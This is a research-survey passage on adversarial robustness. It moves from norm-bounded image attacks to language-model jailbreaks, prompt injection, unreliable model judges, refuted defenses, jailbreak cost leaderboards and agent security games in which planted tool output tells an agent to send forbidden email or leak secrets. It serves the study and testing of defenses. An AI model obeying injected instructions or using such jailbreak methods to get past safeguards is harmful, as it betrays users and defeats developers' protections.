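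For current models, the correction is modest. The other 1,902 altered images still looked like the right class to at least some of the judges, and the model got all of them wrong. Invalid images already make up more than a quarter of this model's failures, and better training can't remove them, so they will matter more as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid images from the test or designing attacks that must preserve the label. Both remedies need human judgment, which the norm bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

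### Performance against other kinds of change

Small-perturbation robustness is more valuable as a minimum requirement if achieving it also brings a model closer to stronger guarantees. According to most of the evidence, robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to others.

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist small ℓ∞ changes, ℓ1 changes (with absolute values summing to at most 2000/255), and rotations combined with shifts. They then let an attacker pick the more damaging of two kinds of change for each image.

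| Training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ changes | Under the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Under the worse of ℓ∞ and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 changes only | 53.4% | 53.1% | not reported |
| Rotations only | 0.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| Both kinds in the column | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ changes lost most of its accuracy once the attacker could use another kind of change instead. Training on both kinds recovered most of that accuracy, but learning to resist one kind made the network less resistant to the other. With rotations, for example, the network trained on both reached 65.7%, compared with the 71.0% that would have been possible without this tradeoff.

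They also proved that the loss can be total. Their proof uses an artificial task similar to the one Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used to show a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. One feature is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Many other features, say 10,000, each average +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the class, with random variation much larger than that average.

If a classifier relies on the strong feature, small ℓ∞ changes hardly matter, but an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can use all of it to flip that feature. If the classifier instead adds up the 10,000 weak features, it is right about 98% of the time, and an ℓ1 budget of 2 barely affects a sum that averages 200. But an ℓ∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 turns an average of +200 into −200, and accuracy falls to about 2%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average better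 than 50% accuracy against the two attackers, the accuracy it would get by always giving the same answer.

The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, and the experiments suggest that it is milder for real images, where training on both kinds of perturbation lowered accuracy by roughly five points. But an attacker can also mix the two. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with a partial ℓ∞ change, each scaled down to stay within a shared limit, the accuracy of the network trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

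Results on MNIST were worse. Separate networks could each resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes well, but one network trained against all three was only about 50% accurate against the strongest of them. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, much like the classifier that turns pixels black or white. This stops ℓ∞ changes too small to cross the threshold, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can push a few pixels over it. The threshold also obfuscates the gradient, so the network withstood the attacks used in training without becoming robust to ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes.

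Physical attacks show a similar gap. Wu and colleagues tested face-recognition networks against an attacker who prints a pattern on eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the picture. The best ℓ∞-trained networks stayed below 40% accuracy against strong versions of this attack, and they had lost about 20 points on ordinary faces. Randomized smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even against fairly weak versions. On stop signs with stickers, most of the ℓ∞-trained networks were barely better than an undefended one, while the best smoothed network kept slightly more than 60% accuracy. The tests used only ten people's faces and 40 stop signs. The same networks did much better against the norm-bounded changes they had trained on, so Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack rather than to a general failure of training.

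Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test for ImageNet models from attacks not used in training, including four new ones. They found that existing defenses provided little robustness to these attacks.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 records of Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model are more encouraging, but they involve only small changes measured by norms, so they don't show that the model would resist stickers or rotations.

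Even a larger budget under the same norm can defeat a model. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST networks trained for changes of 0.3 have very little robustness at 0.4. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that ordinary adversarial training still generalizes poorly from one budget to another. It proposes a single model that adapts to the size of the attack and also copes with budgets it did not train on. However, the model needs the attack size as an input, which a real attacker would not disclose.

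*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds that defenses against more natural changes, such as distortion or partial covering of an object, share the narrowness of defenses against norm-bounded changes. They usually exploit some property of the particular change and don't extend to others. Replacing the norm bound with one realistic attack would therefore make the test more relevant but might not produce models that generalize any better.

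### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who call norm-bounded robustness necessary may mean that stronger guarantees logically require it, that research should start with it, or that studying it produces useful methods. The evidence is different for each claim.

Robustness to small perturbations is logically necessary for guarantees against a stronger attacker under three conditions, which defenders of this claim often leave unstated. The attacker must be able to make every small change and know enough to find the harmful ones, and changes that alter the correct label must not count as successful attacks. These conditions hold for a white-box attacker who edits image files within a small perturbation budget, but not for one who can only apply a sticker, must keep a program working, or has only five guesses. A developer relying on this argument should therefore check the conditions for the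 relevant attacker, which is usually easier than defining everything that attacker can do.

The claim that small-perturbation robustness is a necessary first step for research rests on Rando and colleagues' argument that small, exact problems should be solved before large, vague ones. They acknowledge that norm-bounded robustness remains unsolved after a decade. Their argument is sound when the large problem contains the small one, but otherwise it is only a guess about difficulty, and there is evidence against it. Wu and colleagues reported high robustness to eyeglass frames and stickers in 2019, when the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still about 60%. They achieved this by studying a different small problem, in which the attacker places one rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with anything.

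Gilmer and colleagues also propose starting with an easier problem, but theirs is resistance to simple random changes, which they call "a necessary step" toward resisting an expert. The inclusion argument holds here because both attackers can make the same changes and the expert only searches better. A tester can also measure this resistance by sampling. But passing a random test is a very low minimum standard, and such a test would not have exposed most of the broken defenses that gradient attacks did.

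The strongest of the three arguments for norm bounds is that they are a source of methods. In each of the following cases, the technique carried over to a new attacker, although the trained model did not. Wu and colleagues' successful defense was adversarial training with the rectangle attack in place of the norm-bounded one. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* produced the first proofs against patches by extending interval bound propagation, a method developed for small changes that tracks the range of possible values through a network layer by layer. By the paper's own account, that method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, and the later patch defense adapted randomized smoothing to overcome this.

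Adversarial training needs an attack fast enough to run throughout training, and Tramèr and Boneh found that the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change it covers. Showing that work on small perturbations is useful for stronger guarantees also doesn't show that it is necessary. Gilmer and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Globerson and Roweis that gave worst-case guarantees for classifiers against an attacker who deletes pixels. Researchers were therefore already training against a worst case, under a different limit on the attacker, eight years before the altered panda image made small perturbations popular.

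## What changed when language-model defenses were tested without a shared bound

Research on adversarial robustness stopped using a shared norm bound when it turned to language models, which makes the move a rough natural experiment. If the bound had kept researchers honest in their claims, research without it should have gone worse. Some of the same people worked in the field before and after the change. Carlini and Tramèr, for example, broke image defenses for years and then helped write the paper by Rando and colleagues that diagnosed problems in language-model research.

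It is a poor experiment, though, because several other things changed at the same time.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Input | pixel values, which an attack can adjust gradually | words, which an attack can only add, remove or swap |
| Output | one label from a fixed list | free text |
| Access | usually a model with public weights | often a closed service that its developer keeps updating |
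| Limit on the attacker | a fixed budget, such as 8/255 | almost none |
| Scoring | compare two labels | decide whether a text is harmful |

Any of these changes could make defenses harder to build or test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bound. But some problems in language-model research changed in fewer ways, which helps separate the causes.

### The diagnosis

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have become harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. Success is hard to define because developers want a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and none of these properties has a formal definition. Early studies of jailbreaks searched the model's answer for set phrases. Most studies now ask a second language model, called a judge, whether the answer is harmful. People without specialist training would often do no better than the judge, since they can't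 tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

The attacker usually has no limits, since a language model is supposed to withhold certain content whatever the prompt. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would be pointless against a classifier, because the attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

Without limits on attacks, some successful attacks mean very little. For example, a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it may get it back, but this reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues see no clear standard for excluding such cases.

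Automated attacks also became weaker. On images, algorithms such as projected gradient descent take little compute and find adversarial examples far better than any person could. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that this was unusual, because in most of computer security people find the best attacks and use software only to assist them. The field returned to that situation with language models. Text can't change by small amounts, and "harmful" is not a quantity that an algorithm can maximize, so automated attacks were slow, needed a lot of compute and were often worse than a skilled person. Defenders therefore had no equivalent of AutoAttack and no strong automated attack to train against.

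This part of the diagnosis is going out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The following month, *Claudini* showed that AI agents had begun to design better attack algorithms.

Finally, results are hard to repeat. RobustBench requires entrants to submit their trained models, whereas the developers of many leading language models keep the weights secret and change the models without notice. A tester may also be testing a whole system, with filters before and after the model, and be unable to tell which part stopped an attack.

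Other researchers describe much the same situation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable test setups sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly. More than a year later, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, still called evaluations fragmented and criticized most of them for reducing their results to a single attack success rate.

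Xu and colleagues do offer a formal definition of a jailbreak. If P is the harmful request and R is the model's response to the altered prompt, the attack succeeds when

Judge(R, P) = true

This is less exact than the norm-bounded game it resembles, because all the difficulty is now in defining the function Judge. The general security game of Villa and colleagues has the same problem with its condition φ.

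### Jailbreaks and unlearning

Machine unlearning is a more informative case than jailbreaks because it originally had an exact definition, which jailbreaks never had. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. The original requirement was that a model that had unlearned an example must be indistinguishable from one that never trained on it. Retraining from scratch without the example meets this requirement by construction, and researchers have found other exact solutions.

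With language models, the goal shifted from forgetting specific training examples to forgetting whole topics, such as bioweapons or the contents of the Harry Potter books. No one can list all the training examples to remove, because a model can learn the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles. Dangerous knowledge about bioweapons also overlaps with biology and virology that the model is supposed to keep. Even if a model no longer produces a fact, its weights may still hold it, and an attacker can recover it by retraining the model.

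Rando and colleagues list seven possible difficulties and mark which ones affect each area of research. Jailbreak research faces all of them except unclear boundaries between training examples, and unlearning research faces all except irreproducible results.

Unlearning helps narrow down the possible causes. If reproducibility is not among its problems, closed models can't be what makes it hard to evaluate. Discrete text doesn't fully explain the difficulty either, because an attacker who retrains the model changes its weights, which can be adjusted gradually. The remaining explanations are a vaguer goal and a stronger attacker. This case can't separate their effects, but it suggests that losing an exact definition makes evaluation harder even when researchers can still inspect the model.

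In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker can write almost anything in the web page or document that an AI assistant reads, so no bound applies. But the attacker's goal is often exact, such as making the assistant send an email its user did not ask for, and a tester can check whether the email went out without asking a judge. Some test environments check the outcome this way. According to Rando and colleagues, many studies still simulate the assistant's surroundings and have a judge score the results, because a realistic environment is expensive to build.

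### Two properties in one score

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, are less inclined to treat the earlier research on images as an example to follow. They argue that misaligned research objectives had already held back robustness research for a decade. Even with a norm bound in place, researchers focused on improving a target metric and neglected rigorous, standardized evaluation, so they produced improvised defenses that seemed to work until someone tested them properly.

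One of their complaints about current practice is that a single score mixes alignment with robustness. Alignment here means how reliably a model refuses undisguised harmful requests, and robustness means how well those refusals survive an attack. Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to two models.

| | Complies with the plain request | Complies under attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
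| Model A | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 2 | 45 | 43 |

The usual score is the success rate under attack, which makes B look more robust. B is arguably the safer model overall, but the attack raised the success rate much more on B than on A. A developer could also improve the score by teaching the model to refuse more plain requests, without making it any harder to attack. Image researchers avoided this confusion by reporting clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. Language-model researchers could likewise report results with and without the attack, though this would require a second set of tests.

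Schwinn and colleagues also warn that sanity checks from image research no longer apply. Checks that vary the budget are meaningless when there is no budget. In principle, a white-box attack should still do at least as well as a black-box one, but on text, people who see only a model's answers often beat gradient attacks. That check would therefore flag nearly every evaluation and no longer help identify the bad ones.

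### How far model judges can be trusted

A judge saves a lot of labor, and earlier studies had found that judges usually agree with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a later study led by Schwinn, tested whether this agreement holds for the unusual text that models produce under attack. The team attacked four openly available models with five methods and had people rate 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

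The team then compared four judges with the human ratings on a subset containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. On average, the judges did only slightly better. One widely used judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% on another's. Combining the judges' votes did not help much because they shared many mistakes. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

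The people rated only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so these figures leave out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, and a judge is right on 99% of those but on only 55% of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is then nearly 95%. High agreement in earlier studies and near-chance accuracy in this one can therefore both be correct. But accuracy on the flagged responses matters more for measuring attacks, because those responses make up the reported success rate.

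The paper's totals also conflict with its percentages. It lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, respectively. If the counts are right, the shares are reversed, and almost four in five of the responses that the first judge flagged were harmless.

Errors of this kind do most harm when an attack makes many attempts. Researchers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any one of the responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags just one harmless response in 1,000. After 10,000 attempts, which is the most that one of the tested methods makes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

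1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

The attack would then appear to succeed on almost every request, even if the model never produced anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. For example, a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 40% give a corrected rate of 32%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

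Defenders can benefit from a judge's mistakes too. Rando and colleagues describe a defense that filters the model's answers with a program similar to the judge. It blocks whatever the judge would have flagged, so it may get a nearly perfect score while letting through all the harmful text the judge misses. Attackers may also target the judge itself. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges remain open to manipulation, and that their resistance depends heavily on which model is the judge and how its instructions are worded.

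*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers two partial remedies. It recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, and it provides a set of 41 requests on which the judges were right 70% of the time. That accuracy is better, but image researchers were recording gains of one or two percentage points, and a 30% error rate could easily hide a gain of that size or make one appear where there was none.

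### Twelve refuted defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers beat twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

This history offers some evidence for the value of precise threat models. Nearly all image-defense papers in 2020 attempted an adaptive attack. Five years later, defenders of language models commonly tested against a fixed list of prompts that had worked on older models, or ran a standard attack without adjusting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider the state of adaptive evaluation strictly worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. The field had largely lost a practice it had learned with difficulty, and weak claims were published.

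But Nasr and colleagues attribute the decline to the lack of effective automated attacks, so the missing bound may not be the cause. A defender of an image classifier could run a strong test overnight, while a defender of a language model had to hire skilled people or rely on a list of attacks. Even if a bound had limited the attacker to, for example, twenty added words, searching for an attack would still have been slow and unreliable.

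The refutations themselves count more directly against the need for a shared bound, because the team didn't need one to make them. For each defense, the team followed the evaluation procedure of the paper that had proposed it, added a few benchmarks, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring. Each claim therefore came with a test that it could fail, and the attackers knew what they had to defeat. The outcome was much like that of the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented all thirteen image defenses they examined. Neither sample was random, so the two totals don't give comparable failure rates. Still, the 2020 study shows that a shared bound had not prevented false claims about image defenses.

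A testable success criterion and adaptive attackers may therefore be enough to refute claims as bold as these. If a defense is supposed to stop nearly every attack and more than 90% succeed, the claim is false even if the scoring is off by ten or twenty points. If the original paper had claimed only to reduce the success rate from 50% to 40%, the same scoring might have been too imprecise to test the claim.

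Defenses are also harder to compare than to refute. Nasr and colleagues caution that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because the defenses had no common evaluation procedure. RobustBench could rank classifiers because they all faced the same test. The twelve refutations show that all twelve defenses are weak, but they don't reliably show which is the least weak or whether later ones are improving. Measuring modest progress requires a shared test. The norm bound provided one, though a shared test may not have to be a norm bound.

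### Objections to the pessimistic reading

Among the replies that Rando and colleagues present to their own argument is that the difficulty comes from finally studying real attackers, as critics of norm bounds had asked. That is a fair point, but researchers can study a real problem and still measure it badly, and the twelve defenses were meant for real problems.

Another reply is that some of the new problems may be easier to define. An image classifier should label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, so the right answer depends on the input. A rule that a language model must not explain how to build a bomb applies in every context. If an output is always wrong, no one has to work out whether the attacker changed the input enough to change the correct answer.

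The difficulty then lies in the output. The same dangerous knowledge can be conveyed in countless ways, and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions whose answers may be harmful only in combination. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by detecting harmful intention in the model's internal representations, whatever words it uses. Rando and colleagues are skeptical because later attacks got past similar detectors in image research.

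A more practical reply is that companies don't need perfect robustness. They can put filters, monitors and other layers around a model and keep the details secret, which lowers the chance that any given attack works. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but object that it also keeps outsiders from studying the system properly. They add that such restrictions have led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

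The last reply is that newer models are clearly harder to break. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but they doubt that the worst case has improved much, since most models still produce harmful text under attack. Testers have since measured both the average and the worst case.

### The effort needed to break safeguards

The most direct evidence comes from records of how long successful attacks take. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, which concerned biological misuse, the institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

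The worst case did not change. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. So the second system was no more secure than the first against someone with the skill and a free day, but it would stop a casual user who relies on tricks from the internet. A count of broken systems would not show this progress. Nor would the tests by Nasr and colleagues, who deliberately gave attackers ample computing power to find out whether a defense works at all. They don't consider a defense truly secure if a rented cluster of processors can beat it in a day.

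The gains are also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reported that breaking a model's defenses took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with openly available weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The fortyfold figure describes one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it is weak evidence about the typical model or request.

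Greater general ability does not seem to produce these gains. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack. Test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Both Davies and the institute conclude that resistance depends mainly on how much a developer invests in defenses.

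*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measured attackers' effort in money. It reported tests of four leading models under identical conditions, with several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. A jailbreak counted as universal within one of these areas if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests there, and the report estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

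| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably more than $14,000 |

This test supplies much of what Rando and colleagues found missing. It uses the same attacks on every model, and its success criterion is a number that someone could dispute. It doesn't need a norm, because it fixes the required level of success and measures what the attacker has to spend to reach it. Robust accuracy does the reverse, measuring how often attacks succeed within a fixed budget. The weak point is still deciding whether each answer is harmful, and measuring the attacker's spending doesn't make that decision more exact.

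Like accuracy under attack, such figures give only an upper bound on robustness. The institute's experts needed seven hours, but a cleverer attacker might need one. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it, as the 10-minute result shows. FAR.AI's prices assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

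## Whether realistic attackers can be defined precisely

Critics and defenders of norm bounds both want exact rules, so they could compromise on exact rules for a realistic attacker. For images, however, such rules usually have to refer to what people see. *SoK*, the survey of attackers' knowledge, tries to cover all of Gilmer and colleagues' types of input with a "human-like distinguisher", which tells adversarial images from ordinary ones as well as a person could. This definition is general, but nobody can compute it. *SoK* concedes that human perception has no well-established mathematical framework, and it treats ℓp norms as approximations. Most attempts to define a realistic attacker therefore either leave the decision to people or use rules that a computer can check without knowing what people see.

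### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues published their critique, researchers at Google and OpenAI announced a contest with no limit on how an attacker could make an image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the rules, and Goodfellow was one of the organizers. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker, who has the model's code and weights, breaks it with a single image that clearly shows one of the two objects but that the model labels as the other. The image can be a new photograph, a 3D rendering, a composite or the output of an image generator (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

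An image counts only if everyone who judges it, at least three people, is certain that it contains one of the objects and not the other. The object must also be whole, unobstructed and large in the frame, and it can't be a toy or a painting. These rules exclude random noise and images of a bird riding a bicycle. They favor the defender, as the organizers intended.

A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so a model may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean images and has to label the rest correctly. It may abstain on everything an attacker sends.

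Half of the prize money was for the first defense to survive 90 days after the organizers "staked" it, meaning they offered a small reward for breaking it. The other half was for attackers. Defenders could also pay for the stake themselves and get the money back if nobody won it. The proposal did not specify the total prize money.

The contest is a far harder test than robust accuracy, because a model loses if it fails on a single image. But it can't measure partial progress. The CIFAR-10 models of 2018 and 2025 would both have counted as broken, although robust accuracy rose by about 30 points over that period.

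Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the image. Brown and colleagues warned that uninteresting defenses could pass the warm-up, and they wrote one that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the input and rounding the model's outputs to 0 or 1. In September 2018, an ordinary network on the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* scoreboard scored 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. An entry from December 2019 by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test. These scores all exclude the 20% of images on which a model was least confident.

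The organizers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Their page still says so, and Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* dates the last code change to September 2020. The full contest apparently never opened, so nobody knows whether its rules would have worked. A later contest without a norm bound was held, but *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes its purpose as finding better attacks. It allowed large, visible changes as long as people would still see the same thing.

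### Physical attacks in the GARD program

In its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, the US military's research agency, DARPA, had researchers test defenses in scenarios on a shared software testbed called Armory. According to the program's page, DARPA's *GARD*, evaluations often use simplistic measures that may have nothing to do with security. The program also produced a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), a DARPA official gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

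A physical attacker can be given exact rules, as in the program's seventh evaluation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that attackers could fill a patch with any colors because the patch took up only a small part of the scene. Software can check whether an attacker changed anything outside the patch, and a gradient attack can search for the most damaging patch.

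Even so, the test left out many physical conditions because the evaluators pasted the patches into finished images. A real sticker has to work under changing light and weather, and among other objects that affect how it looks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* came closer to these conditions by rendering the patches inside a driving simulator.

DARPA planned to end the program in fiscal year 2024 and passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. In a March 2025 presentation for a new program, DARPA (2025) still told prospective contractors that most earlier academic work ignored physically realizable attacks.

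### Limits on money, queries and time

A cost-based threat model limits how much the attacker can spend but not which inputs they can use. Suppose a spam campaign earns $200, and getting past a filter costs $50. A better filter raises that cost to $300. The attack still works every time, so the filter's robust accuracy is zero, but a spammer who wants a profit will give up.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that every threat model should weigh costs and benefits for both the attacker and the defender. The designer first compares the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack to judge how likely an attack is. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage an attack would cause to estimate the risk, and finally asks whether the risk justifies the cost of a defense. The attacker's gain need not match the victim's loss and may be far smaller.

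Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers and found that 27% did not mention cost. Many of those that measured it overlooked people's time, which Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating from how long it took to write the attack's code, though they admit this is imperfect. People's time may be the larger expense. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that computing an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature.

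Apruzzese and colleagues set no numerical limit, but a tester can add one, for example by counting an attack as successful only if it takes fewer than 1,000 queries. The advantage of a query limit over a norm bound is that a company can enforce it by counting the requests from an account. But an attacker can open more accounts, so the number of queries again depends on how much money the attacker can spend.

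Money and working time are harder to check because they depend on the attacker's skill, on prices and on whether someone has already published the method. Cost estimates from one evaluation, such as FAR.AI's for four language models, are comparable with each other, but estimates from different years or testers may not be.

### A bound on improbable text

For language models, the closest counterpart to a norm bound is a limit on how improbable a prompt can be. Many automated attacks append a string of gibberish to a harmful request. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) allows only prompts whose N-gram perplexity, a measure of how much they differ from ordinary text, is below a fixed limit.

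They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words) occurs in a collection of about a trillion tokens. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

with one added to each pair's count so that no pair has probability zero. The perplexity of a passage is the geometric mean of 1/P over its pairs, so rare pairs raise it. A prompt is within the bound if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose that number so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

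Eight tokens contain seven consecutive pairs. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a strange pair has a probability of 1 in 10 million. A prompt with two strange pairs has a perplexity of about 13,900 and passes, while a prompt with three has a perplexity of about 51,800 and fails. The attacker can therefore use some odd wording, but not a long stretch of it.

Anyone can check the bound by looking up counts in a table, and the result is the same whichever model is under attack. A company can also enforce the bound by rejecting prompts that exceed it.

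The first results showed again that attacks can fail simply because they haven't been adapted to a constraint. The bound stopped the two strongest attacks almost completely when Boreiko and colleagues ran them unchanged. They then adapted the attacks to try only replacements that stay within the bound. The best adapted attack, a random search over the added text, succeeded on 82% of requests on average across ten small open models, compared with 89% without the bound. Attacks designed from the start to produce fluent text succeeded on 10% to 19%.

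Researchers can tighten the threshold, much like ε. When Boreiko and colleagues set it so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, the best attack's success rate on Llama 2 was about 25% at most. But a company that used this threshold would reject one ordinary text in twenty.

Boreiko and colleagues also compared their measure with an older one, which uses the target model itself to score how natural a prompt looks. On 50 requests to Llama 2, the best attack succeeded 62% of the time under either measure but needed about 4.5 times as much computation under the older one. They regard the extra computation as false security, because a tester with a fixed computing budget might stop too early and conclude that the model is robust. Someone who judges security by how much computation an attack needs could call the same increase a modest gain.

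The bound measures form rather than meaning, a weakness it shares with the norm it imitates. A politely worded harmful request falls well within it, while a harmless question in Finnish may fall outside because the collection was mostly English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but none of the Chinese. The threat model therefore often excludes attackers who write in Finnish, even though they are a real threat.

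The other half of the definition, what counts as a harmful answer, is no more exact than before, because another language model still judges this. On 2,000 answers that two of the researchers had labeled, it missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4% of the other answers. Success rates can be compared across attacks and models as long as everyone uses the same judge, but small differences mean little.

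### A fixed list of forbidden questions

Another way to define a win is to choose the forbidden questions in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a contest to test filters on a Claude model's inputs and outputs. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could write whatever they liked, but they won only if one universal jailbreak drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded, though this version of the filters also blocked many harmless requests.

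Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online in February 2025, with eight questions. Within about a week, four people got through all eight. Only one had a clearly universal jailbreak, and two used different prompts for different questions.

The criterion suits a company worried about someone who needs help with every step of a long project. It excludes an attacker who needs only one answer or is willing to find a new trick for each question. The outcome also depends on the success rate the organizer requires. A prompt that works on nine questions out of ten fails under Anthropic's rule but would count as universal under FAR.AI's, which requires success on just over three-quarters of the requests in an area.

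Each organizer also chooses the questions and decides how detailed an answer must be to count. Two companies that each report no universal jailbreak may therefore have run tests of very different difficulty. Results are comparable only when one tester applies the same list of questions to several models.

### Security games for agents

Deciding who has won is easier when the attacker wants an agent to do something, because a program can check for the action. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define three security games on this principle. In one, a planted instruction tries to change a summary. In another, it tries to extract a different customer's secret. The third concerns tools, and it runs as follows:

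1. The challenger picks a tool that the user has allowed, such as one that creates support tickets, and a forbidden one, such as one that sends email. It also picks a marker, a unique string that stands for using the forbidden tool.
2. The agent is due to read the output of some other tool. The challenger supplies either a routine status message or the attacker's text, which tells the agent that the next step is to send an email and that it should output the marker.
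3. The defense may edit this text before the agent reads it.
4. The agent responds.
5. A program searches the response for the marker. If it is there, the attacker has won.

As in cryptography, the attacker's advantage is a difference: the share of wins with the planted text minus the share with the routine message.

Alpay and Alpay tried six defenses on two small models, with eight tasks per game. In the tool game, the undefended agents output the marker in 15 of 16 attacked runs. Marking the untrusted text with delimiters and a warning reduced this to 11. Deleting the forbidden tool's name and marker from the text reduced it to zero. In the game about secrets, the delimiters seemed to backfire, with nine leaks instead of the three that occurred with no defense. The attack never worked on the undefended agents in the summary game, so that game showed little about the defenses.

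The zero is weaker evidence for the defense than it seems, because the defense deleted the string that the program searches for, so the agent could have lost only by producing that string on its own. An attacker who described the forbidden action in other words might get past both the defense and the check, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their test misses paraphrases. They also used one fixed attack per task and did not adapt it to the defense. Their error bound implies that measuring an advantage to within 0.1 with 95% confidence could take about 740 pairs of runs, but each figure here is based on 16.

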